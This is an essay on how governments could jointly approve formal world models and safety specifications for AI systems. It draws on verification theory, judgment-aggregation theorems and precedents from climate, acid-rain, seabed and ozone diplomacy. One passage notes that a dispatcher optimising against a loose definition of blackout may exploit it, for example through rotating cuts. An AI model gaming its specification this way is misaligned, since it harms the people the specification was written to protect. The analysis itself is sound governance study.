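When IPCC delegates delete a passage they cannot agree on, the chapters still contain it, but a verifier uses only the model it receives. The effect of deleting a clause from that model depends on whether the clause was an assumption, which rules events out, or a hazard, which lets them in.

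Suppose the plenary deletes A's assumption that the lines fail independently. Removing a premise can make some conclusions unprovable but never makes new ones provable, a property logicians call monotonicity. If A's certificate still passes its check without the assumption, B has more reason to trust it. If it fails, A's engineers have to find another proof, but the deletion has not given anyone false confidence.

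Suppose instead that the plenary deletes the clause under which a storm can bring down both lines. The model now contains fewer possible events, and proofs become easier. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the general theorem that if one model can match every behaviour of another, any property of all possible behaviours that holds in the first also holds in the second. So every dispatcher that was always safe in the model with storms is still safe in the model without them, and some that were unsafe now pass. The theorem covers properties that either hold or fail, but a probability ceiling behaves in much the same way, since deleting one cause of blackouts removes its share of the total.

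Proofs in such a model also mean less. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example of a requirement that every request be followed by an acknowledgment, which is true of any system that never receives a request. Engineers say that such a requirement passes vacuously. In the dispatcher example, B might have secured a clause requiring the dispatcher to restore power within an hour whenever a storm brings down both lines. If the model no longer includes storms, that clause is true even of a dispatcher that cannot restore power.

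Experienced engineers make this mistake without any political pressure. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who observed in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure is old and concerns computer chips, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for world models, but it shows that people who write formal requirements for a living often fail to notice when one is empty.

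Deleting a clause from the specification has a similar effect. Suppose B has persuaded the plenary to add a limit on blackouts within any single province, to protect its border province. Each clause is a condition that a system must meet. If delegates later drop this one to settle a quarrel, every dispatcher that passed before still passes, and so may others that leave the border province dark every winter.

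Deleting whatever delegates can't agree on would therefore not be neutral. A government whose dispatcher copes badly with storms could get the storm clause deleted by objecting until the others gave up. Objecting in the same way to an assumption would make the resulting certificates more trustworthy. Delegates would need to know which kind of clause they were discussing, which the wording does not always make clear. "Both lines fail together only in winter storms" includes one hazard and assumes there are no other causes, so deleting it would remove both the hazard and the assumption.

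The effect also depends on how the model handles events that no clause mentions. Such an event cannot happen in a simulation, but a proof from a list of axioms has to allow for it because nothing restricts it. So the same deletion could make a certificate easier to obtain in A's software and harder in B's.

### One phrase, two definitions

Approved summaries often contain words that the parties have deliberately left undefined, such as "developed" and "developing" in 2022. A verifier needs a definition of every term, and if the plenary doesn't supply one, engineers in each country will write their own after the session.

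Suppose delegates approve the sentence "No blackout may affect more than a million homes for over an hour." A's engineers count the homes without power at the same moment, while B's count all the homes that lose power during one emergency. Now suppose that electricity runs short one winter night, and the dispatcher cuts off three separate groups of 400,000 homes, one after another, for 70 minutes each. The blackout stays within the limit by A's count, which never exceeds 400,000 homes, but breaks it by B's, which reaches 1.2 million.

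A's certificate is correct, and both governments would file it under the sentence they had approved. But B's energy minister would take it to mean that no such night could occur. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and B might not learn of the difference until a blackout.

Concepts that are harder to define than a blackout, such as harm, would cause more trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm as vague, since people dispute whether anyone has been harmed in borderline cases. They note that engineers can often replace such a concept with something easier to measure, but that the replacement may stop tracking the original once a system optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable when people make it a target.

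Past experience is therefore a poor guide to how much a definition matters to the dispatcher. If A's and B's counts agreed in almost every case in the grid's records, delegates might reasonably conclude that the choice between them was a detail. But a dispatcher that searches for the cheapest plan allowed under A's definition may discover that rotating cuts are allowed, and the rare case in which the counts differ then becomes routine. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for systems with strong planning abilities.

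### When every clause has a majority

Consensus on thousands of clauses would be slow, and governments tired of deadlock might be tempted to vote instead. But voting on connected questions can produce results that contradict each other, even when every government is honest and consistent.

Suppose that A, B and a third country, C, must decide whether a certificate should be enough to connect the dispatcher to the shared grid. All three agree that it should be if and only if the storm model is accurate and the ceiling is strict enough. Suppose they answer as follows.

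| Country | Is the storm model accurate? | Is the ceiling strict enough? | Is a certificate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each country's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that everyone agrees follows from them. If the plenary voted clause by clause, it would approve a model and a specification that two of its three members think inadequate.

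List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts, where a majority of judges may hold that a contract was valid and a majority that the defendant breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. With more premises, the group can even unanimously reject a conclusion when a majority accepts each premise. In List and Pettit's example, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each premise (the danger is serious, the device is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable), yet all three workers reject the purchase.

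They then prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge a list of propositions that includes at least two basic claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Whenever a proposition is on the list, so is its negation. Every member's judgments must meet three requirements:

- Completeness: for each proposition on the list, the member accepts it or accepts its negation.
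- Consistency: the member never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: the member accepts every proposition on the list that follows from others that he or she accepts.

A procedure turns the members' judgments into one set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit ask it to satisfy three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments that meet the requirements above.
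- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgments with each other.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition and every combination of judgments.

The theorem is that no procedure satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

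The table contains most of the proof. Let P be "the storm model is accurate" and Q "the ceiling is strict enough". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must treat propositions with equal support alike. P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, so the group accepts all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, the first two imply "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, and the group did not accept P. Larger odd groups give the same result if the extra members come in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. In an even group, the members can split equally over "P and Q". The group must then accept both it and its negation, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

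### What consensus leaves out

A consensus rule avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving up completeness. Suppose a group accepts only what all its members accept. If they all accept P and all accept Q, each member, being logical, accepts "P and Q", so the group does too. The group never contradicts itself, since no member does. The rule also treats all members and all propositions alike.

The drawback is that many questions get no answer. In the example of the three countries, the group would accept nothing at all, because B objects to the storm model, C objects to the ceiling, and A would object to a statement that either was wrong. List and Pettit call the general condition of such a group a "state of suspended animation" and say that the gaps are rarely harmless. An SPM can have gaps, because readers can still use the sentences that remain. But if a plenary fails to agree on how often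 storms bring down both lines in a world model, either the verifier lacks a number it needs or the model treats such storms as impossible.

Letting the group leave some propositions undecided does not allow many other procedures either. *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List, 2006) drops completeness and keeps universal domain, systematicity and deductive closure, adding only that the group must adopt any set of judgments that all its members share. For lists of propositions such as P, Q and "P and Q", the only procedures left are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. If the procedure must also treat all members equally, only unanimity remains. The IPCC's practice falls between rule by a fixed subgroup and unanimity, since any government may object but most stay silent.

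Counting silence as consent also weakens the protection that unanimity gives, because unanimity guarantees consistency only if delegates accept only what they believe. In practice, B may let A's clause on line failures pass because A let B's clause on operators pass, or because the session has run late into the night. The approved text can then contain a contradiction that no single government believes.

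List and Pettit describe a slower version of the same problem. A political party promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its two earlier decisions affect the answer. Delegates who approve clauses from Monday to Friday would likewise find by Thursday that the earlier clauses had already settled some of the later ones.

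List and Pettit also discuss requiring large majorities. The group's judgments stay consistent if a proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members, where k is the number of propositions on the list, counting a claim and its negation as one. With 195 governments and 195 propositions, every government would have to agree, and a world model would contain far more propositions than that. Simple majorities also keep judgments consistent if the members can be put in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Governments might line up this way from the most cautious to the least, but a country with frequent storms and well-trained operators could easily be strict on one clause and relaxed on another.

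The solution that best suits formal models is for governments to decide only on the premises and derive the rest by logic. Ratification would work roughly this way, with the verifier deriving the conclusions. But governments would have to agree on which questions are premises, and List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about this. A's government might start from the model and accept whatever it implies about the dispatcher. B's might be more certain that the dispatcher is dangerous than it is of any failure rate, and so conclude that some clause must be wrong. Both approaches are reasonable, and a procedure that recognises only the first would look rigged to B.

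### Seeing what an amendment does

Delegates could partly overcome these difficulties because they can check what an edit to a formal text does. When IPCC delegates add "may" to a sentence, nobody can calculate how much information they have removed, and critics have had to compare drafts years later. With a formal model, staff could rerun the calculation after each amendment. In the heatwave example, everyone would see that the third cut brings the dispatcher under the ceiling.

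Software can also search for contradictions, as the prover Leo-II did when it found one in Gödel's axioms. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found it time-consuming to understand and check the prover's result, and had to reconstruct it in another program before they could present it to non-specialists. Delegates might therefore get a warning within minutes but no explanation until after the session had ended. A contradiction may also exist even if the search doesn't find one.

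Engineers can also test for empty requirements. To check whether B's clause on restoring power passes vacuously, an engineer replaces "the dispatcher restores power within an hour" with a statement that is always false and runs the verifier again. If the clause still passes, the dispatcher's behaviour was irrelevant to it. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that a more robust version of this test takes a great deal of computation for some kinds of requirement, but is no harder than the original verification for requirements about all possible behaviours, which include many safety requirements.

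The test would catch the deletion of the storms only if some clause of the specification mentioned them. If the specification just capped the yearly probability of a blackout, that probability would still depend on line faults, heatwaves and operators, so the model would meet the cap too easily, but not vacuously.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Given A's and B's ways of counting homes, such a system should be able to produce the night of the rotating cuts. Delegates could then argue about that night instead of the word "blackout". This would be an advantage over an SPM, where the parties may never learn that they understood a word differently. But it works only if both governments have written down their definitions, and a government may not want to do that while it is still bargaining.

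Speed may also be a problem. Proving that a complicated AI system stays within its limits could take hours or days, and engineers may need a new proof if a single clause changes. In a session with dozens of amendments a day, delegates would probably see quick estimates during the debate and the full result later.

Instant feedback would also help a delegation that wanted to misuse the procedure. If it could see the total after every change, it would know how far the total still had to fall, and could search overnight for the three smallest amendments within the authors' ranges that would let a particular dispatcher pass. IPCC delegates, by contrast, can only guess how a minister will read a softened sentence.

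Nor can any of these tools tell whether a number is right, or whether the first draft left out a hazard.

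## Technical models and methods that governments have agreed on

Governments have never ratified a world model for an AI system, but they have several times had to agree on a technical model or method that affected what each of them would pay or give up. Four cases are useful comparisons: the rules for counting greenhouse gases, a model of acid rain in Europe, a model of the profits from mining the deep seabed, and the expert panels that advise on protecting the ozone layer. Governments rarely edited this material clause by clause. They found other ways to satisfy themselves that it was acceptable, and it is not obvious which mattered most.

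### The rules for counting emissions

The nearest precedent is the set of guidelines that the IPCC publishes in addition to its assessments. Officials use them to calculate how much greenhouse gas their country emits and absorbs each year. A task force of experts writes the guidelines, and governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. The Panel then adopts a short overview chapter section by section and accepts the technical volumes without debating their wording. It handled a 2019 update of the main 2006 edition this way, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025).

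Most of the methods rest on one formula:

emissions = activity × emission factor.

For fertiliser, the activity is the amount of nitrogen that farmers spread, and the factor is the share that escapes from the soil as nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The 2006 edition gives a default of 1 per cent. A country that uses this default and whose farmers spread 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen reports that 1,000 tonnes escape, in the form of about 1,571 tonnes of nitrous oxide.

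A country that distrusts a default value can replace it without asking anyone to amend the guidelines. Tier 1 methods use the defaults, Tier 2 methods use factors measured in the country, and Tier 3 methods use detailed models or direct measurement. Countries should use Tier 2 or 3 for their largest sources and must document the evidence. They must also recalculate earlier years whenever they change a method, so that the effect of a new factor is not mistaken for a real cut in emissions. Foreign experts working under the climate treaties then review the figures.

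Guidelines accepted by the IPCC become compulsory only through a separate decision under a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted and the treaty's parties had agreed on, and any later revision applied only to targets set after that revision. Under the Paris Agreement's rules, every party must use the 2006 edition, and a later version becomes compulsory only if the parties agree. Industrialised countries did not have to use the 2006 edition until reports due in 2015, and in 2021 the parties to the Paris Agreement made the 2019 update optional.

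The delay leaves governments using outdated numbers. The 2019 update distinguishes between climates and puts the loss from synthetic fertiliser at 1.6 per cent in wet climates and 0.5 per cent in dry ones. With those factors, the country in the example would report about 2,514 tonnes of nitrous oxide if it is wet and 786 if it is dry. Governments also counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide throughout the first Kyoto period (2008 to 2012), although the IPCC had raised the figure to 25 in 2007. They knowingly kept the old figure because they had used it to agree their targets. A proof certificate would raise the same difficulty, since it holds only for the version of the world model that the verifier used.

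Agreed definitions can also differ from the ones scientists use. The guidelines let a country count all the carbon that its managed forests absorb as the result of human activity, while global carbon models count much of that uptake as a natural response to rising carbon dioxide. Grassi and colleagues' *Reconciling global-model estimates and country reporting of anthropogenic forest CO2 sinks* (2018) puts the gap at about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a tenth of global emissions. Countries and modelers are counting different things under one name, as A's and B's engineers did with homes in a blackout, so neither side has made a mistake.

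### A volume that governments removed

The Panel leaves the methods to experts but decides which subjects they may write about, and delegates have fought over this choice as hard as over any Summary for Policymakers (SPM). The latest dispute concerned a report on how to count carbon dioxide that countries take out of the air or capture at factories and store. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC to estimate carbon removal technologies in special report by 2027* (2024), experts met in 2024 and shortlisted techniques that needed a method. The Panel was then to decide on the list, which it might change, before authors wrote the methods.

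The experts proposed seven volumes, the last on removing carbon dioxide directly from seas and other waters, for instance by adding alkaline minerals so that seawater absorbs more of the gas. In Hangzhou in early 2025, delegates postponed this volume and agreed on the rest of the framework. The session ended more than 30 hours late, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) records that many of the smallest delegations missed the final decisions.

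In Lima that October, Palau, Belgium, France, Switzerland, Austria, Germany, and Antigua and Barbuda opposed the volume. They doubted that the techniques were effective, scalable, legal, or environmentally safe. Only the first doubt bears directly on whether anyone could measure the carbon removed, while the others are reasons not to use the techniques. Belgium said afterwards that including the techniques would have sent the wrong signal. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technique that experts had recognised.

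A contact group settled the matter by dropping the volume. In exchange, the Panel agreed to hold an expert meeting on two of the ocean techniques and to update the report as needed in the next assessment cycle. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* describes the meeting, planned for 2026, as a compromise.

This deletion is probably cautious. A country that removed carbon dioxide from the sea would have no agreed way to subtract it, so its reported total would be too high. Deleting a source of emissions would make totals too low, just as deleting the storm clause would make the dispatcher look safer. Delegates in Lima were choosing between a possible undercount and a possible overcount, but nothing in the Bulletin's account suggests they discussed it in those terms.

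Since then the authors have been able to work. The IPCC explains that the report keeps the structure of the 2006 edition so that officials can use the two together. Experts were reviewing its first draft by November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *Clima, l'IPCC chiama gli esperti a contribuire al nuovo rapporto sulla rimozione* (2026). A companion report covers short-lived pollutants that affect both air quality and warming. More than 130 scientists from over 50 countries met to work on it, according to Pluboard's *IPCC experts meet in Rome to advance 2027 climate emissions report* (2026), and the IPCC (2025) planned to publish it in the second half of 2027.

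The main threat to both reports in 2026 was the dispute over the next assessment's timetable, which also delayed the IPCC's budget. In March, Saudi Arabia had already suggested that the budget might benefit from being considered alongside the timetable (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Carbon Brief reported that the budget agreed in December allows work on all planned reports to continue into 2027, though one of its journalists had heard that this means only until the next session, in March 2027. The secretariat has also warned that the IPCC will run out of cash by the end of 2028 without more contributions. A body that maintained a world model could be delayed in the same way by a dispute unrelated to the model.

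### Acid rain and the RAINS model

In 1979 European states from both sides of the Cold War, together with the United States and Canada, signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Sulphur from power stations was crossing borders and acidifying lakes and forests. A 1985 protocol required each party to cut its sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by 30 per cent. This wording let the Soviet Union comply by reducing the sulphur that blew across its western border. The flat rate also ignored that some emissions do far more damage than others and some are much cheaper to cut.

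For the protocols of 1994 and 1999, negotiators turned to RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). Its builders worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, which scientific academies from both blocs had founded in 1972. The model divides Europe into squares 150 kilometres wide. For each square, scientists estimate a critical load, the amount of deposition below which, on present knowledge, no significant harm occurs. RAINS then searches for the cheapest set of national emissions that keeps deposition in every square within a target:

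minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σᵢ tᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every square j.

Here Eᵢ is country i's emissions, and Cᵢ is the cost of keeping them that low. The coefficient tᵢⱼ is the share of country i's emissions that lands in square j, bⱼ is background deposition, and Dⱼ is the target.

An invented example shows why the result could be unwelcome. The sulphur reaching a lake in country Y has to fall by 6,000 tonnes a year. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs 600 euros in country X and 300 euros in Y, but 30 per cent of X's sulphur reaches the lake and only 10 per cent of Y's. Keeping a tonne out of the lake therefore costs 2,000 euros in X and 3,000 in Y. The cheapest plan is for X to cut 20,000 tonnes, at a cost of 12 million euros, to protect a lake in another country. If X could persuade the modellers that its cuts cost 1,000 euros a tonne, the cheapest plan would be for Y to make all the cuts.

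Governments had opportunities of this kind because they supplied much of the data. They sent in forecasts of their energy use, and national centres calculated critical loads for their own soils and waters. Common methods limited these opportunities. The centres followed a shared manual, and a Dutch institute combined their results and filled the gaps for countries that sent nothing. RAINS also assumed that pollution-control equipment cost much the same everywhere, and adjusted for local conditions such as the size of power stations. A government could correct those local figures but could not submit its own cost curve.

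A task force of government experts met regularly to question the modellers and decide which scenarios to run. The task force compared RAINS with two other models, from Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute. The modellers made RAINS small enough to run on a personal computer, so delegations could try it themselves.

The calculations showed that no affordable plan would bring every square below its critical load. For the 1994 protocol, negotiators settled on closing 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical load in each square, with the critical load set to protect 95 per cent of the ecosystems there. The protocol's first annex lists these loads by square. Governments therefore ratified one part of the model, roughly equivalent to a safety specification, but not the equations or the cost data.

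Governments also did not accept all the results. Under the 60 per cent scenario, Britain would have had to cut its sulphur emissions by about 80 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000. It agreed to cut them by 50 per cent by 2000, 70 per cent by 2005 and 80 per cent by 2010, ten years later than in the scenario.

The 1999 protocol, signed in Gothenburg, covered four pollutants and three kinds of damage, which made the calculation much harder to follow. Protecting a single sensitive square could impose large costs on distant countries, and the square's critical load might be wrong. The modellers therefore allowed a shortfall in one square if the same country did better than required elsewhere. The final ceilings were meant to cut Europe's sulphur emissions by 63 per cent between 1990 and 2010, nitrogen oxides by 41 per cent and ammonia by 17 per cent. Most were weaker than those in the scenario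 at the centre of the talks, and for many countries they required little beyond existing law.

RAINS thus set the starting point for bargaining but not the outcome. Every delegation knew what the least-cost plan would have required of Britain, so each departure from it was visible. *Using Computer Models in International Negotiations* (1999), by Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann, is one of the main accounts of the process. Hordijk and Amann had led work on the model, so they were partly judging their own success.

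### Rival blocs and a model of seabed mining

The UN conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to decide what companies should pay to mine the deep ocean floor for manganese nodules, lumps of rock that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries wanted large payments, because an international authority would share them out. Industrialised countries said that large payments would stop anyone from mining. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially, so neither side could cite actual profits as evidence.

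In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. Daniel Nyhart, published a computer model of a hypothetical mine. A user entered costs, metal prices and payments, and the model calculated the company's rate of return. The US Department of Commerce had paid for the model and the conference had no part in its design, so developing countries at first had good reason to distrust it.

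James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation, explains in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) how this changed. Quaker and Methodist groups that followed the conference arranged informal seminars where delegates could question the MIT team. The team explained its assumptions, acknowledged weaknesses and calculated the effects of delegates' proposals. The results embarrassed both sides. They indicated that some payments developing countries favoured would discourage mining, but they also undercut industrialised countries' claims about how little a mine could afford.

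The timing of payments mattered as much as their size. A hypothetical mine that costs 500 million dollars and then earns 100 million a year for 20 years has a return of about 19.4 per cent. If the company also pays a fee of 60 million dollars at the start, the return falls to about 17.1 per cent. If it pays the same 60 million in equal instalments over the 20 years, the return is about 18.8 per cent. An authority that could wait for payment would therefore deter investors much less, and could ask for more in total.

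Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on payments, used this kind of reasoning to bring the two sides together. Under the 1982 convention, companies could pay either 5 per cent of the value of their metals for ten years and 12 per cent afterwards, or a lower charge plus a share of profits. That share started at 35 per cent and could rise to 70 per cent for a very profitable mine that had recovered its costs. Sebenius adds that the model gave delegations a respectable reason to abandon positions they had defended in public.

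Delegates never approved the model, and only the payment terms entered the treaty. The United States refused to sign the treaty, partly because of its rules on mining, and a 1994 agreement cancelled the detailed payment system before any company had mined under it. Two blocs had come to trust a model of an industry that did not yet exist, and the common expectation that mining would soon be profitable had proved wrong.

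When the International Seabed Authority began working on new payment rules, it again commissioned a financial model from MIT. African states disputed the model's assumptions and argued that the proposed payments were too low. Although the new modellers came from the same university, they did not have the trust that the earlier team had earned in the seminars.

### Advice that governments do not approve

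The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three panels, covering ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, advise its parties. The parties set the panels' tasks and nominate many of the experts but do not approve the reports. The scientists write their own executive summaries. At meetings, delegates question the panels' leaders, ask for further work, and then negotiate over what to do.

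Governments have acted on this advice. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, known as CFCs, by the end of the century. After the panels' first reports in 1989, the parties agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

The technology panel's committees include many engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. They have a financial interest in the answers, but they also know whether a substitute works. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson's history of the treaty, gives these committees much of the credit for the rapid phase-out. Their members identified feasible cuts and often made them at their own companies. That explanation depends on industry having something to gain from substitutes, and a state whose AI system is failing its test may have no comparable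 incentive.

The protocol also has a small table that works like a ratified set of model parameters. It gives each chemical an ozone depletion potential, which is the damage it does per tonne compared with a reference chemical. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by this number to check whether they are within their limits. The parties can change the numbers without a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change then binds all parties.

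The parties have not updated the main values as scientific estimates have changed. The table gives 10 for halon 1301 and 3 for halon 1211, two chemicals used to fight fires. The science panel's newer estimates are around 15 or higher for halon 1301 and more than 6 for halon 1211. The outdated values have done little harm because the parties later banned production of both chemicals, and the weights don't matter when the limit is zero. The dispatcher's ceiling is 1 in 10,000, not zero, so an outdated failure rate could determine whether the dispatcher passed.

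Relations between parties and experts became more strained when the experts' advice determined what individual countries were allowed. Farmers used methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting chemical, to fumigate soil, and after its phase-out a committee assessed each country's requests for exemptions. The United States asked for by far the largest amounts. The parties needed an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle the dispute over exemptions.

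The biodiversity panel IPBES, founded in 2012, copied the IPCC's procedure, including line-by-line approval of summaries. Templeton and Wilkins report that Inger Andersen, who heads the UN Environment Programme, told the IPCC in March 2026 that other such bodies use its rules as a model. In 2016 IPBES governments approved a summary about the use of scenarios and models in biodiversity research. It advises on how to choose and use models but leaves the models themselves to scientists.

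### Where the trust came from

Governments relied on this material, plausibly because they had edited it, had supplied its inputs, or could run it themselves. The cases differ on all three points.

| Case | Did governments edit it? | Did they supply inputs? | Could they run it? | What became binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory guidelines | They chose the subjects | Yes, for their own emissions | Yes, with free IPCC software | The method |
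| RAINS | They chose the targets | Yes, on energy use and critical loads | Yes, on a personal computer | Negotiated ceilings and a table of critical loads |
| MIT seabed model | No | Very little | Only by asking the MIT team | Payment terms, later cancelled |
| Montreal Protocol panels | No | Partly, through the experts they nominated | Mostly not | Phase-out dates and a table of weights |

Government editing explains the least about why governments accepted these models and methods. They relied on all four without reviewing the technical content line by line. Where they intervened, they decided what to cover or how strict to be. The MIT model is the clearest example, because the delegates who came to trust it had no say in building it.

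Letting governments supply the inputs seems to have mattered when a model contained facts about particular countries. A government would be unlikely to let foreigners decide how much acid its forests could stand, but no country had a seabed mine of its own to describe. Much of the dispatcher's world model would describe B's lines, weather and operators, so B would probably insist on supplying that part. A would then worry that B had skewed the figures, and common methods like those behind RAINS would reduce that worry but not remove it.

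Being able to run a model helped, but delegates did not need to operate it themselves. In the seabed talks, they could bring a proposal, see the calculated results, and question the people who had done the calculation. RAINS offered something similar through its task force, and the Montreal panels do so when parties send them questions. This kind of access seems to be the most common source of trust in these cases, though the evidence comes largely from participants.

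The cases are also mostly successes, which makes any single explanation look stronger than it is. The World Bank helped to fund an Asian version of RAINS in the 1990s, but no Asian treaty on sulphur followed. Europe had a convention, a monitoring network and a group of governments that already wanted an agreement.

Governments also risked less by trusting these models than they would by trusting a rival's AI system. If Britain disliked RAINS's results, it could bargain for ten more years to comply. Governments couldn't bargain over a certificate in this way, because the dispatcher either meets the ceiling in the agreed model or fails.

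Scientists could also check some of the inputs against measurements. Monitoring stations across Europe measured how much sulphur fell. In 2018 scientists sampling the air found that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen although countries reported almost no production, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Nobody could check the dispatcher's model in this way. If storms bring down both lines once in 1,000 years, the two governments could watch the grid for decades without learning whether the number they had agreed on was right.

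## How existing AI assessments involve governments

Governments already receive expert reports on AI much as they received the seabed model and the ozone panels' findings, which they came to rely on without editing. About thirty governments advise on the International AI Safety Report, and a United Nations scientific panel reports to a yearly forum of member states. The United States and China have also begun talks of their own. A plenary for world models might grow out of any of these, but none of them has governments approve a scientific text line by line, and nobody appears to have asked any of them to approve a formal model.

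### Governments advise and scientists decide

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, it commissioned a report on the science of AI safety and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026. In it, more than a hundred experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work.

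Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country nominates one person. According to a British government notice, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, the panel's role is to advise the chair, Yoshua Bengio, on content and to promote the findings at home. Many members are scientists rather than diplomats. Canada chose its chief science adviser, and Australia's Department of Industry lists a research director at the national science agency as the country's member. For the second edition, the panel gave Bengio "technical feedback only", and the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

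This gives the chair much more power than IPCC authors have. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), gives an example from the interim version. Ireland's representative thought "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". At an IPCC session, Ireland could have contested one sentence after another until the tone changed. Instead, the text stayed the same and the report included a brief note of Ireland's dissent. IPCC governments try hard to avoid such a note, but this one did Ireland very little harm because nobody had expected consensus.

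The arrangement is also fast. The interim version took about six months, while the IPCC usually needs five to seven years for a full assessment. Writing on the first edition finished in December 2024. OpenAI then announced striking test results for a new model, and Bengio added a note about them before publication. His team also issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. A plenary of governments could hardly have approved updates that quickly.

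But governments that have no say over the text also have little reason to stand by it. The British notice, last updated in July 2025, refers to 30 nations on the panel, and Bengio and colleagues count 29 for the second edition. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, dropped out, and Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine in February 2026 that it had declined to back the new edition. China, India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the larger European states are among those that nominated a member. Nominating a member falls well short of endorsing the report, because members give advice and their governments do not sign anything.

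It is unclear whether a right to approve the text would have kept the United States involved. The country had approved six IPCC assessments but still announced its withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026.

The British government set the report's procedures on its own, and IISD, which publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, notes that the secretariat sits inside Britain's AI Security Institute. Nothing suggests that Britain has steered the findings, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival's AI system would probably want the staff to answer to someone other than the rival. Pouget and colleagues also point out that the interim version used only published sources, with no way to take in classified or proprietary data. B's records of storm damage to its power lines might well be confidential, and without them A's engineers would never have learned that the lines fail together.

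A body like Bengio's could probably write a good first draft of a world model, but country A could not learn from its report whether country B accepted the draft.

### What people mean by an "IPCC for AI"

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" became common in 2023, but they did not all propose the same thing. In October of that year, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed in the *Financial Times* a body of independent experts that would tell governments what AI systems could do and what was likely to come next. It would have the IPCC's reputation without its most unusual feature, the government approval sessions. The report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley a few weeks later is closer to their proposal than to the IPCC.

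Others wanted governments to be more closely involved, and the Carnegie paper by Pouget and colleagues is the fullest early argument for this. It came out of a workshop in July 2024 and has 24 authors, who do not all agree with every point, so it is better evidence of what specialists were thinking than of what would work. Pouget and colleagues argued that governments are more likely to act on a report they helped to write, but that their involvement slows the work and may weaken the findings. They also argued that a report covering only the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate the many countries more worried about missing the benefits, while a broader report would give governments more to disagree about.

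"The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks" concluded that no single organisation could manage the whole task of assessing AI's risks, and proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, which scientists and governments would write together, much as they do in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly assessment of advanced AI alone. The UN report would bring legitimacy, the independent one would bring speed and technical depth, and each could draw on the other.

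Pouget and colleagues applied a version of the ownership argument from climate negotiations to the UN report. They thought reaching consensus was valuable in itself, because the officials who took part would go on to work on AI elsewhere. They admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since similar bodies had had less influence, the IPCC itself had become more politicised, and intergovernmental institutions had become more gridlocked. The IPCC has since failed to agree on a timetable for its seventh assessment, which makes this caveat look stronger.

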